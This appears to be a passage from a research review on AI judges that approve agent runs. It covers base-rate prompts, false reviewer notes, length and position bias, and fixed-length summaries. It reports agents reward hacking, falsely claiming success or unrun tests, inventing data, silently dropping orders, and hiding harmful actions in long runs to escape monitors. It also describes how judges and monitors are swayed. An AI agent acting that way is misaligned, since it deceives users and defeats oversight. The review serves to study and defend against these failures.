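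The yes-or-no factual task is the closest of the four to an approval check. If rewording changed verdicts on agent runs at the same rate, it would alter 57 verdicts in every 1,000 beyond the judge's ordinary noise. If about 2% of runs involved serious misconduct, those 1,000 runs would include only 20 serious cases. Rewording could change verdicts less often for agents, since so many runs are plainly fine, or more often, since a run is much longer than a factual statement.

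The study includes no OpenAI judges, and nobody independent checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing. A judge could reasonably hold a statement to a different standard when asked if it is "accurate". The researchers withdrew an earlier version in which one instruction reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge look less stable than it was. Anyone who tests several wordings of an approval question could make the same mistake, especially when switching between "approve" and "object".

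The software that runs a judge can also make it less consistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of rewording also shrank, from 20.6 points to 12.4, because agreement that is already low has less room to fall. A small wording effect is therefore reassuring only if the judge is consistent to begin with.

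### Longer instructions change which mistakes a judge makes

Designers often respond to bad verdicts by adding detail to the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested this with ten models and prompts of three lengths. The shortest prompt gave a bare instruction, and the longest added principles, a procedure and a larger set of examples. The models judged whether each of 600 answers to very difficult questions matched the known correct answer.

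Accuracy averaged 96.5% across all the designs and barely changed with the length of the prompt, but the mix of errors changed a lot. Wrong approvals made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts. About 17 of those would be wrong approvals with the shortest prompt, compared with about 11 with the longest, and the rest would be wrong rejections. A designer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference, even though a wrong approval can do far more harm than a wrong rejection.

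Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts and modest reasoning effort, since neither choice hurt accuracy. That advice may not apply to approval checks, because the judges they tested were given the correct answer, whereas a judge of an agent's method has to infer what the user would accept. Detailed prompts did bring judges closer to human raters on a more subjective task, rating how toxic a sentence is. The reported accuracy is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers took the correct label for most items from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts.

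The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. On answers where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, GPT-5.5's errors were all wrong rejections, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all wrong approvals. A prompt that corrects one model's leniency could make another far too strict.

### Telling the judge that most cases are innocent

Some prompts go further and tell the judge what it is likely to find. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained a small programming agent of the same name and checked its runs for reward hacking in two stages. First, simple text-matching rules flagged 21.3% of runs for suspicious signs, such as the agent inspecting old versions of the code or editing a test. Three language models then judged the flagged runs by majority vote and confirmed attempted hacking in 2.5%, apparently of all runs, which would be a little under one in eight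 of those flagged.

The judge's prompt includes the sentence "Most candidates are false positives." It instructs the judge to reject bad flags and to answer "unclear" when the evidence is ambiguous, because a wrong accusation is worse than an abstention. The message containing the run repeats the warning.

Most of the prompt defines specific types of misconduct, each with examples and exceptions, and lists suspicious patterns that are usually innocent. For instance, reading an old version of the code is normal debugging, but reading a version from after the bug was fixed reveals the answer. The prompt explains how to tell these apart, mainly by checking the dates. An agent may also rewrite a test for a good reason, so the judge must check whether the correct fix would make the new test pass. The judge must quote evidence from the run for every type of misconduct it confirms.

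This is a detailed version of the question "did the agent break a rule?", and it has the same limits. If the agent says that its tests passed when it never ran them, the judge must note the false claim but may not call the run a hack on that basis alone. This distinction suits a team checking whether its benchmark scores are real, but a user who learned of the false claim might well refuse the work.

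The sentence about false positives gives the judge a base rate, which is the share of cases that are guilty before anyone looks at the evidence. A judge needs one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a run is guilty equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier that evidence is in a guilty run than in an innocent one. Suppose the evidence is ten times likelier in a guilty run:

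- If 2.5 in every 21.3 runs are guilty, the odds start at 0.133 and rise to 1.33, so the probability of guilt is 57%.
- If 2 in every 100 runs are guilty, the odds start at 0.020 and rise to 0.20, so the probability is 17%.

The same evidence justifies more suspicion of a flagged run than of one picked at random. A judge that isn't given a base rate has to assume one, and it may take a flag as a sign that someone has already found a problem.

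But strong evidence should outweigh any ordinary base rate. If the evidence is 1,000 times as likely in a guilty run as in an innocent one, the probability of guilt is 99% for the flagged run and 95% for the random one. So if stating the base rate changes the verdict on a run in which the agent clearly downloaded the answer, it is biasing the judge. A designer can test for this by having the judge rule on a few clear-cut cases with and without the sentence that states the base rate.

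Kim, Shi and colleagues print one case in which the judge confirmed a hack despite the warning. The agent had to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The rules flagged it for fetching the official fix, and the code it submitted matched that fix almost word for word. The researchers don't report how the verdicts would change without the warning, so this one case can't show whether the warning is harmless overall.

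The statement would also be wrong in other settings. If a designer copied the prompt into a check where people had already reviewed the flags, most candidates might be guilty. The base rate can also change over time, because a new version of an agent may cheat more often. The confirmed rate can't prove the warning right, since the judges who produced it had read the warning. It would be better for the prompt to give a measured figure and the runs it came from, and for people to recheck some of the cases the judge cleared.

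The prompt also needs separate sentences for how often flagged runs are innocent and how bad a wrong accusation is. A designer can check "Most flagged runs are innocent" against the runs, whereas "A wrong accusation costs more than an abstention" is a decision about what to do when unsure. FrogNano's developers could let uncertain cases go because they were counting hacks. A check that guards a user's database would need to send uncertain cases to a person.

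### False notes from an expert

Unlike a base rate, which describes runs in general, a note from an earlier reviewer is about the run being judged, and it can outweigh evidence the judge collected itself.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The judges decided whether agents had completed their tasks in about 980 runs from five datasets. The tasks included editing databases, arranging files, researching claims on the web and fixing software. Separate checking programs supplied the correct answers.

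Each judge assessed a run three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note contradicting that verdict and had the judge assess the run three more times. If the judge had passed the run, the note said that a domain expert had determined "with confidence" that some requirements were unmet. If the judge had failed it, the note said the expert had found every requirement met. The note gave no reasons.

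| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with false notes on the runs it had judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Opus went from the most accurate judge without notes to the least accurate with them. Its rate is 40% with each dataset weighted equally. Sonnet did best, but it had produced the agent runs in two of the datasets, which may have made it more likely to stand by them.

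Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because a judge's majority verdict can change from one set of three tries to the next. The reported rates include that noise, whereas Bellibatlu and colleagues subtracted it when they measured the effect of rewording. The noise matters little for a rate of 38%, but more for a weaker note that Brown and colleagues also tried, in which someone admitted to having "only skimmed" the run and thought it might be unfinished. That note overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts, against 31% for the expert's note in the same comparison.

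### What gives a note its force

Brown and colleagues varied the note in a separate experiment with Sonnet 4.6. The judge read failed runs and marked which of seven or nine types of error each contained. Notes claimed that the errors were present, and the researchers measured what share of the types the judge had not marked on its own it added after reading the note. For example, if it marked two of seven types on its own and five after reading the note, it had added three of the remaining five, or 60%.

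| What varied | Wording or source | Share of remaining errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | Says that someone should check for them | 22% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Unnamed | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Another language-model judge | 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |

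The researchers had no independent record of which errors were present, so some of the additions may have been correct. But a claim affected the judge far more than a request to check, although both mentioned the same errors. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

A note also had much more effect when it appeared in the judge's standing instructions, or in a message after the agent's run, than when it was inserted as if the agent had written it. Reviewers' comments usually reach a judge through its instructions or a message, where they do the most harm.

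By these measures, the flags in FrogNano's prompt are fairly weak notes, because they come from an automated checker and appear under a heading that labels them as possibly wrong. The sentence about false positives may therefore partly counteract the flags, which would otherwise make the judge more likely to confirm them.

### A lean toward condemning correct work

On four of the five datasets, false notes were more likely to make judges fail good work than pass bad work. On database tasks, notes claiming the agent had failed overturned 61% of correct pass verdicts, while notes claiming it had succeeded overturned 34% of correct fail verdicts. On web research the figures were 53% and 14%. An approval check that passes reviewers' suspicions along to the judge would therefore probably reject a lot of good work.

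The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, where notes claiming success overturned 36% of correct fail verdicts and notes claiming failure overturned 21% of correct pass verdicts. Brown and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been familiar with this public benchmark. The agents' runs also often contained passing tests, which make a judge less likely to accept a claim of failure and more likely to excuse a remaining fault. Programming agents usually leave such tests, so false claims of success may be the greater danger in judging their work.

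### How judges that checked still went wrong

Some judges reached the right verdict but abandoned it because a reviewer's note disagreed. In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge counted the records, checked their contents and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.99. With a note claiming the run had failed, it made similar checks and concluded that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it marked the run as a failure, writing that it would "defer to the expert's judgment". Brown and colleagues call this over-trust.

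Over-trust also covers cases where a judge sees the facts the same way but applies a different standard after reading an earlier reviewer's note. In one case, an agent identified a Chinese fiddle in a museum as a huqin, while the museum called it an erhu, which is a kind of huqin. The judge considered the answer close enough when it had no note, but called it a factual error when it had one.

Other judges made up a reason. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files into the correct folders, then decided the agent must have worked in the wrong copy of the directory, even though the judge's own check had shown otherwise. The researchers call this hallucination.

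In a third kind of failure, under-investigation, the judge stopped looking too soon. An agent asked to analyze a company's employee records instead analyzed a table of 12 employees it had invented. Without a note, the judge looked up the real table, found 300,024 employees and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. After reading a note that an expert had found the work complete, the judge looked only at the small table, called the invented data a minor concern and scored the work 95. As in the six-order run, the output looks complete until the judge compares it with what the user asked for.

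Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's, while the two open models had a more even mix of causes. These shares are uncertain because three language models, including Opus 4.7 itself, assigned the labels, but three people who independently labeled 97 reversals found a similar pattern. Their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The models chose the hallucination label nearly three times as often as the people did.

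Giving these judges more time probably wouldn't have fixed the problem. The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps. This doesn't prove that investigating made them worse, because harder cases may both take more steps and leave more room for doubt. But further investigation would do little to help a judge that has already found the decisive fact and set it aside.

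### When deferring is reasonable

Deferring to an expert is often sensible, and these judges were wrong about a quarter of the time on their own. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and a judge 75% of the time, independently. The expert is right and the judge wrong in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%. When they disagree, the expert is therefore three times as likely to be right, so a judge with no other information should defer.

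In the database run, though, the judge had much more information. If its checks justified its stated confidence of 0.99, the same calculation gives the expert only about an 8% chance of being right. A judge can overstate its confidence, but the expert's note offered no fact that could explain the 200 correct records, and the judge didn't find one. It should have looked for a requirement it had missed and, having found none, kept its verdict.

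The notes sometimes helped. When a judge's original verdict was wrong, the contradicting note pointed toward the right answer, and many judges switched to it. Sonnet corrected 81 wrong verdicts, slightly more than the 78 correct ones it abandoned. Opus corrected 150 wrong verdicts and abandoned 287 correct ones.

About a third of the corrections by all four judges came from better investigation. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favorites, but the website blocked the judge from seeing the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the run. With a note alleging failure, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't there. In another 29% of the corrections, the judge simply adopted the note's verdict and happened to be right. The rest came from the judge re-examining evidence it already had.

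The experiment shows that these judges often failed to weigh a note against what they had found. It can't show whether real reviewers' notes would help on balance, because its notes always contradicted the judge and so were right only when the judge was wrong, about a quarter of the time. Real reviewers may be right more often.

Deference also makes a judge's verdict less useful as a second opinion. When an expert and a judge both reject a run, their agreement is stronger evidence than either verdict alone, provided the judge decided independently. A judge that read the expert's verdict first may have done little more than copy it. Designers who want to use both verdicts should combine them after the judge has finished.

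### What the remedies cost

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The first was a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable, with an instruction to the judge to reach its own conclusion. The second was longer advice, drawn from the judge's past runs, to check every requirement against the finished work. The third was an evidence checklist that required the judge to cite something it had observed for each requirement. The fourth was a second pass that reviewed failing verdicts and overturned those that cited no specific fault.

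The last column in the table applies those rates to 100 hypothetical runs, each with a note that contradicts the judge. Without the notes, the judge would get 75 of the runs right.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
| One-line guard | 5% | 12% | 74 |
| Advice from past runs | 8% | 13% | 72 |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | 70 |
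| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 68 |

In this example, the guard raises accuracy from 69% to 74%, even though it lowers the rate of helpful corrections by 18 percentage points and the rate of harmful reversals by only 13. Brown and colleagues emphasize that difference in rates, but there are three times as many correct verdicts to protect as wrong ones to fix. The checklist lowers accuracy slightly. Leaving out the notes altogether would give 75%.

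If the notes are more accurate, the judge can do better without the guard. Suppose the reviewer is right in 60 of 100 disagreements. Without the guard, the judge would correct 18 wrong verdicts and spoil about 7 correct ones, a net gain of 11. With the guard, it would correct about 7 and spoil 2, a net gain of 5. A designer therefore needs to know how often reviewers are right when they disagree with the judge. Having someone settle a sample of those cases would provide an estimate. The guard may also work less well in practice, because it was written to resist a kind of note that was known in advance.

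Another approach is to have the judge record a verdict before it sees any note. The designer can then rewrite the reviewer's claim as a request to check something, since such requests affected Sonnet much less than claims did. In the six-order run, "an expert has confirmed that this work is complete" would become "compare the final list with the orders the user named". If the judge then changes its verdict, it should have to cite the new fact that changed it, and a change without one should go to a person. Brown and colleagues did not test this, and it requires a second round of judging, but it gives the judge the reviewer's useful lead without the conclusion.

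## Keeping length from standing in for merit

Even with a neutral question and no reviewers' notes, a judge may be influenced by how much it has to read. In the six-order run, three different things could be longer:

- **The explanation.** The agent could describe its method in five paragraphs instead of one, which changes nothing about what it did.
- **The run.** The agent could open each delivery record four times. The extra actions might be careful checks or pointless repetition.
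- **The finished work.** The agent could reconcile all six orders, and the result would be longer because it contains more.

A judge that prefers six reconciled orders to three is responding to content rather than length, but the two are hard to separate.

### Estimating the effect of length

The best-known attempt to correct for length comes from chatbot rankings. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, gives a chatbot 805 instructions. For each one, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the chatbot's answer with a baseline answer and gives the probability that the chatbot's is better. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

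Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that length could easily change a model's win rate. The baseline model's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. It rose to 64.3% when they told the model to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

Their correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

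P(chatbot wins) = σ(model + length + instruction)

The model term measures how good the chatbot is compared with the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is φ × tanh(d), where d is the difference in length between the two answers divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The number φ measures how strongly the judge's preferences follow length for this chatbot. Because tanh levels off, increasing an already large difference in length has little further effect.

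After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, predict the preference again for every instruction, and average the predictions. The average estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that for one instruction the model term is −0.3, the instruction term is +0.1, φ is 0.8, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61.

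- With the length term, the sum is 0.41 and the chatbot wins with probability 60%.
- Without it, the sum is −0.20 and the probability is 45%.

The chatbot was the favorite only because it wrote more.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when its answers were concise to 51.6% when they were detailed. The benchmark's ranking of chatbots also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from unnamed chatbots. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 chatbots compared, chance could account for some of that gain (p = 0.07).

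But a regression can't distinguish losses caused by an answer's length from losses caused by poor quality that also made the answer short. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers had a win rate of 3.7% before correction. The regression attributed their losses to length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced that to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

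### When longer answers are better

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object that longer answers usually contain more information, so correcting for length removes some of the credit for that information. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, which is how much information the answer gives the reader. When they repeated the same GPT-4 answer three times, the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. When they asked GPT-4 for a more thorough answer, that answer won more often.

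They also asked people to compare three styles of GPT-4 answer with reference answers. The table gives each style's win rate according to people and according to a GPT-4 judge.

| Style of answer | People | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
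| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People also preferred detailed answers, and the uncorrected judge was closer to them than the length-controlled one was. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence against the correction, but these people were comparing answers of different lengths, while length control estimates the result for answers of equal length. The length-controlled figures are more fairly compared with people's votes at matched lengths, where they are off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points instead of 24.4, 7.5 and 17.3.

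Matching by length did even better, with errors of about one point. For this method, GPT-4 writes five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge then compares the chatbot's answer with the reference in the same range, so nobody has to estimate the effect of length afterward.

Matching has its own weaknesses. The ranges are wide enough to pair a 40-word answer with a 190-word one, which may be partly why concise answers still lost. Matching also pairs a 900-word reply to a simple question with another 900-word reply, so the reply is never penalized for being far too long. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a given length can change its quality.

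An informative answer can also mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers about images and found that they relied heavily on how informative an answer was. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

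An approval check can partly avoid this dispute because the judge doesn't have to decide which answer is better. Under the disclosure test, a longer account of the same actions should not change the verdict unless it adds a fact that matters to the user. A designer can keep the agent's actions fixed, vary only the account, and count any change in the verdict beyond the judge's ordinary noise as bias.

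Neither correction for chatbots applies directly, since both need a second answer to compare against. A regression on both length and order could still estimate how much length affects approval rates across many runs, but it couldn't identify which verdicts were wrong.

### Current judges often punish padding

A designer who assumes that judges favor long text may now correct for length in the wrong direction. *Judging the Judges* tested five models on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

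| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Claude's preference for brevity is uncertain because its score reflects a difference of only six verdicts across 50 pairs. The judges also compared 25 complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that didn't reward filler usually preferred a longer answer when it contained more.

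Newer judges lean more clearly against padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) padded the better answer in each of 500 pairs and tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They counted a model as biased if padding changed more than 5% of its verdicts beyond the changes that repetition alone produced. All five passed that threshold by turning against the better answer, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. The prompt told every judge to ignore length, so that instruction isn't enough to remove the bias.

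An earlier benchmark padded only the worse answer, which makes a judge that dislikes padding look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues exposed the problem by padding the better answer as well. The judges' reaction to the padding may be partly justified, though, because the main advantage of the better answers in these pairs was clarity, which padding reduces.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between the difference in length and the verdict. The judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3-70B, the two that most favored padding in *Judging the Judges*. Ordinary chatbot answers differ in much besides length, and those other differences could hide a real preference for longer text. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't show that a judge will ignore padding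 when two accounts describe the same conduct.

Training may explain some of the reversal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Several recent ones, trained on data chosen to remove the bias toward long answers, penalized verbosity and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a correct one.

An approval judge that penalizes length could also penalize honesty. An agent can claim "All orders complete" in three words, but it needs a paragraph to explain which three orders it couldn't match, what it tried and what the user should check next. Marking down that paragraph encourages agents to disclose less.

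### Confident endings and busy runs

Customer-service agents sometimes tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. Advani studied 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a simulation of airline, retail and telecom support. Agents failed in 1,730 runs and falsely claimed success in 616 of those failures.

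Advani gave five judges a sample of the runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, even with the full task specification.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best score, 0.640, after Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.576 with the message included. Removing the message raised the scores of four of the five judges, but never by more than 0.08, so confident endings explain only part of the problem.

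Advani also found that judges' completion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs that ended in confident language than for runs in which the agent admitted failure. Bias explains only part of that gap, since an agent that says it has failed usually has. But the gap still means that a false claim of success got a higher score than an honest admission of failure.

The evidence that judges mistake activity for success is weaker. It comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for tasks such as email and payments. Three judges read only the list of calls the agent had made, and the best AUROC was 0.54. Advani concludes that the judges treated long, complex sequences of calls as a sign that the agent had completed the task.

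However, the agent had failed in every run in the AppWorld sample, which contained only false successes and admitted failures. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" each time, with equal confidence, would therefore also have scored 0.5. False successes averaged fewer calls than admitted failures on the easiest tasks (23 against 37) but more on the hardest (51 against 34). To show that volume itself sways a judge, someone would have to lengthen a run while keeping everything else the same.

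*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a test for length bias that appends redundant repeated steps to an agent's run and checks whether the judge prefers the longer version, but it gives no results for agents. To adapt the test to a judge that approves or rejects, a designer could have it assess the original and padded runs separately and compare the verdicts. The added steps should only read information, because repeating a refund, for example, would pay the customer twice and give the judge a good reason to object.

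The judges in Advani's study are old, and newer ones may do better. But the runs contained useful clues. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs, while the best judge caught 13%. The classifier was trained on labeled runs from the same benchmark, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

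In some settings, a long run is a sign of trouble. *WorldBench* (2026) tested agents built on nine models and found that success generally fell as runs got longer. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that judges were more accurate on longer runs, largely because the agents had drifted further from the task and their failures were easier to see. So it may be reasonable for a judge to treat length as weak evidence of failure. But an agent can fail without misconduct, and a user may be happy with how it spent 60 steps on a problem it couldn't solve.

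Very long runs can also hide misconduct. Kezendirane cites Martin and Roger (2026), who found that monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless activity. An agent that buries one bad action in a long run could therefore escape notice without writing anything persuasive.

### Giving every run the same amount of description

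One way to limit all these effects is to give the judge a neutral summary of fixed length to read. A wordy agent then gets no more space than a terse one, and a run of 400 actions takes no longer to read than a run of ten.

Several existing systems use prompts that a designer could adapt. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) summarizes programming runs under four headings: the goal, what the agent looked at, what it edited and the path it took. The model writing the summary must describe observable actions without inferring whether they were correct. *The "10th Juror"* (2026), which screens government text for bias, asks for three to six bullet points of evidence with no verdict or interpretation of intent. *GenMem* (2026) instructs the summarizer not to invent evidence and to mark runs in which the agent answered without showing any procedure.

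Applied to the six-order run, such a summary might read:

> The agent was asked to reconcile six orders. It reconciled three and removed three from the list. No instruction to remove them was found. The agent then reported that every in-scope order was complete.

"Removed from the list" is plainer than "narrowed the scope", and the judge learns from the fourth item that the user never agreed to the removal.

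The main drawback of a fixed-length summary is lost detail. A 200-word summary has 20 words per action for a ten-action run but only half a word per action for a 400-action run. Longer runs therefore lose more detail, possibly including the one action that matters.

If a summary leaves out the faulty step, the judge can only guess whether the run was correct. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. For four types of fault that left the agent's final reply unchanged, a judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the correct versions just as often, because the text it read was identical. When told to check every step, the same model caught all the faults of those types and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

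A designer can reduce what a summary loses by reserving space for certain facts, such as anything the agent deleted, any part of the request it left undone and any test it changed. Each item should cite the part of the log that supports it, so the judge can read the original before refusing a run or when something is unclear. A maximum length is better than an exact one, because a summarizer that has to write 200 words about a three-step run will pad the summary.

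Adding a digest to the full log can make a judge's verdicts worse. Kezendirane gave judges the log and then added a list of the changes each action had made. Under one prompt, a small Llama model caught 13 of 14 manipulation attempts with the list, up from 10, but the number of honest failures it wrongly flagged rose from 10 to 20 out of 35. A more capable Gemini model caught 6 attempts, down from 10. The list was accurate and close to decisive, so even good evidence may not help if the judge doesn't use it well.

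### Who writes the summary

The agent shouldn't write its own summary, because it would choose which facts to include and how to describe them. A second language model should describe the run less favorably than the agent would, but it can still pick up the agent's wording from the log. If the agent called a deletion "narrowing the scope", the summarizer may repeat the phrase, and the judge can't trace it to the agent. The summarizer should therefore receive the actions and their results before the agent's explanations, or not receive the explanations at all.

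A conventional program can shorten the log of an agent's run without adding new wording. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes one that fits the log within a fixed length. It compacts long outputs, removes material that repeats earlier steps, and then shortens the longest remaining outputs, starting with the least important kinds. The same log always produces the same text. But shortening the log doesn't make it neutral, so the judge will still read any persuasive passages that remain.

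Someone also has to check what the summarizer leaves out. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) includes a prompt for comparing a neutral summary of a court decision with one written for a particular party and listing the key points missing from the second. A designer could do the same for a sample of runs, comparing the automatic summary of each with a careful one written by a person.

Comparing the automatic summary with the agent's own report would also show what the agent left out, such as the removal of three orders in the six-order run.

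## Controlling for the order in which things are shown

Even when two summaries are the same length, one has to be shown first, and many judges favor whichever comes first or whichever comes last. This bias can affect the result when a designer asks a judge which of two runs of the same task is better, or shows it an honest solution beside a suspected exploit, a kind of comparison that helped the judges in TRACE.

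The questions put to the judge also have an order, and so do the possible answers. In a rubric (a list of criteria), "Did the agent finish everything?" might come before or after "Did the agent delete anything?" The answers might be listed as "approve or refuse" or "refuse or approve".

Even when a judge sees only one run, its yes-or-no verdict can depend on the order of the criteria and the answer options. In Huang's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, listing "no" before "yes" removed almost half of the apparent bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats picking a score from a list as answering a multiple-choice question. Some of the judges tested favored the first option and others the last, even when there were only two options. Reordering the criteria also shifted the scores.

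### How often swapping changes a verdict

To measure position bias, a researcher has the judge compare the same pair twice, with the options swapped the second time, and checks whether it picks the same one. The researcher also repeats the comparison in the original order to see how often the judge's choice changes without a swap.

The table draws on four studies from late 2026. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked judges whether two biological hypotheses described the same mechanism. In *CodeHOI* (Park, Chang and Park, 2026), judges chose between animations of hands handling objects. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) used pairs of chatbot answers, and *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) used edited images.

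| What the judge compared | Judge | Changed by swapping | Changed by repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses, same or different (180 pairs) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 0% |
| Animations (120 pairs) | GPT-6 Astra | 11.7% | Not reported |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.8% | Not reported |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.7% | Not reported |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | Not reported |
| Chatbot answers (100 pairs) | Four small open models | 19% to 47% | 0% |
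| Edited images | Qwen3.5 | 60.9% | 10.5% |

The differences between rows reflect the tasks as well as the judges. "Same or different?" has no winner, so a preference for the first option is less likely to affect the verdict, which may explain the 3%. But the choice of judge matters even when the task stays the same. On one set of 1,120 answer pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases and Llama 3 8B in 76.2%.

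Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal order bias. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) compared videos edited by people with videos edited by models. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it was shown first and 20.2% when it was shown second. Repeated runs in the same order agreed 83% to 87% of the time, so either win rate would have looked reliable on its own. An approval check that always showed the honest solution first could mislead its designer in the same way.

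A designer also can't assume that the first option has the advantage. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries, and its choice depended on their order in 908 cases. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of those cases, and whichever came first in only one. The direction of the bias can also change with the task. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) examined the pairs on which GPT-5.4-mini's choice changed after a swap. The model had favored the first text in 97% of those pairs when comparing how easy school texts were to read, but in 3% when comparing student essays.

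Rewording the prompt may change which verdicts depend on order without reducing how many do. Byun and colleagues tried three prompts on hypotheses they had edited in controlled ways: one without a rubric, one with a detailed rubric, and one with a step-by-step version of that rubric. Swapping the order changed seven verdicts under each prompt. Only two pairs had verdicts that changed under both rubric prompts, and no pair had a verdict that changed both with and without a rubric.

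### Evidence from coding agents

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran a swap test on full records of coding sessions. The judge compared two agents on five aspects of their work, such as the end result and tool use, and scored how much better the second was than the first. Swapping the agents' order should reverse the sign of the score and leave its size unchanged.

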